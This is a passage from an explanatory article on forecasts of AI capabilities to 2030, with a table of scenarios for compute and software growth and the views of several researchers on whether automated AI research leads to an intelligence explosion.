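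According to Tadepalli, an explosion would need two kinds of progress, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. AI systems have to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and software efficiency has to rise fast enough on the tasks they already do. Tadepalli estimates that capabilities are probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is close to the borderline, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so his result depends heavily on the same yearly software rate that other researchers put anywhere from less than 2 to more than 50.

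### What the forecasts assume

The growth scenarios can also give a rough idea of capabilities in 2030. Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, and that its recent 15 points a year match the base case of compute at 5 times and software at 3. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, four years would give:

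| From September 2026 | Index in September 2030 | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 227 | 4,100 times |
| Compute 2 times a year, software independent | 207 | 250 times |
| Power frozen, software independent | 198 | 70 times |
| Compute 2 times a year, software proportional | 193 | 36 times |
| Power frozen, software proportional | 178 | 4.5 times |

In these figures, the slowdown starts immediately, although planned data centres make fast growth in compute likely for at least another year or two. The figures also extend both rules far beyond the models used to find them. Even so, the range is wide enough to explain why forecasters who agree about recent progress can disagree completely about 2030. None of the rows includes self-sustaining acceleration, which could make progress faster than the old pace even without more chips.

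Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress until 2030 could slow or level off, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts something closer to steady, linear progress. It argues that adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and waste, so AI becomes central to its own development without causing an intelligence explosion.

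akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as giving a 60% or higher chance that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. This forecast doesn't settle how fast progress would be afterwards. Fully automated research could still slow down if r is below 1 or if experiments need more chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that current trends point to a system that can develop its own successor only if there is enough compute, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

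A slowdown in compute would also postpone the date at which AI could take over research. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argues that halving the pace of progress would delay an intelligence explosion by only a few years, for example from 2032 to 2037. That holds if the threshold is near and the pace is halved. A threshold five years away at the old pace would be almost 12 years away at 43% of that pace, and more than 27 years away at 18%.
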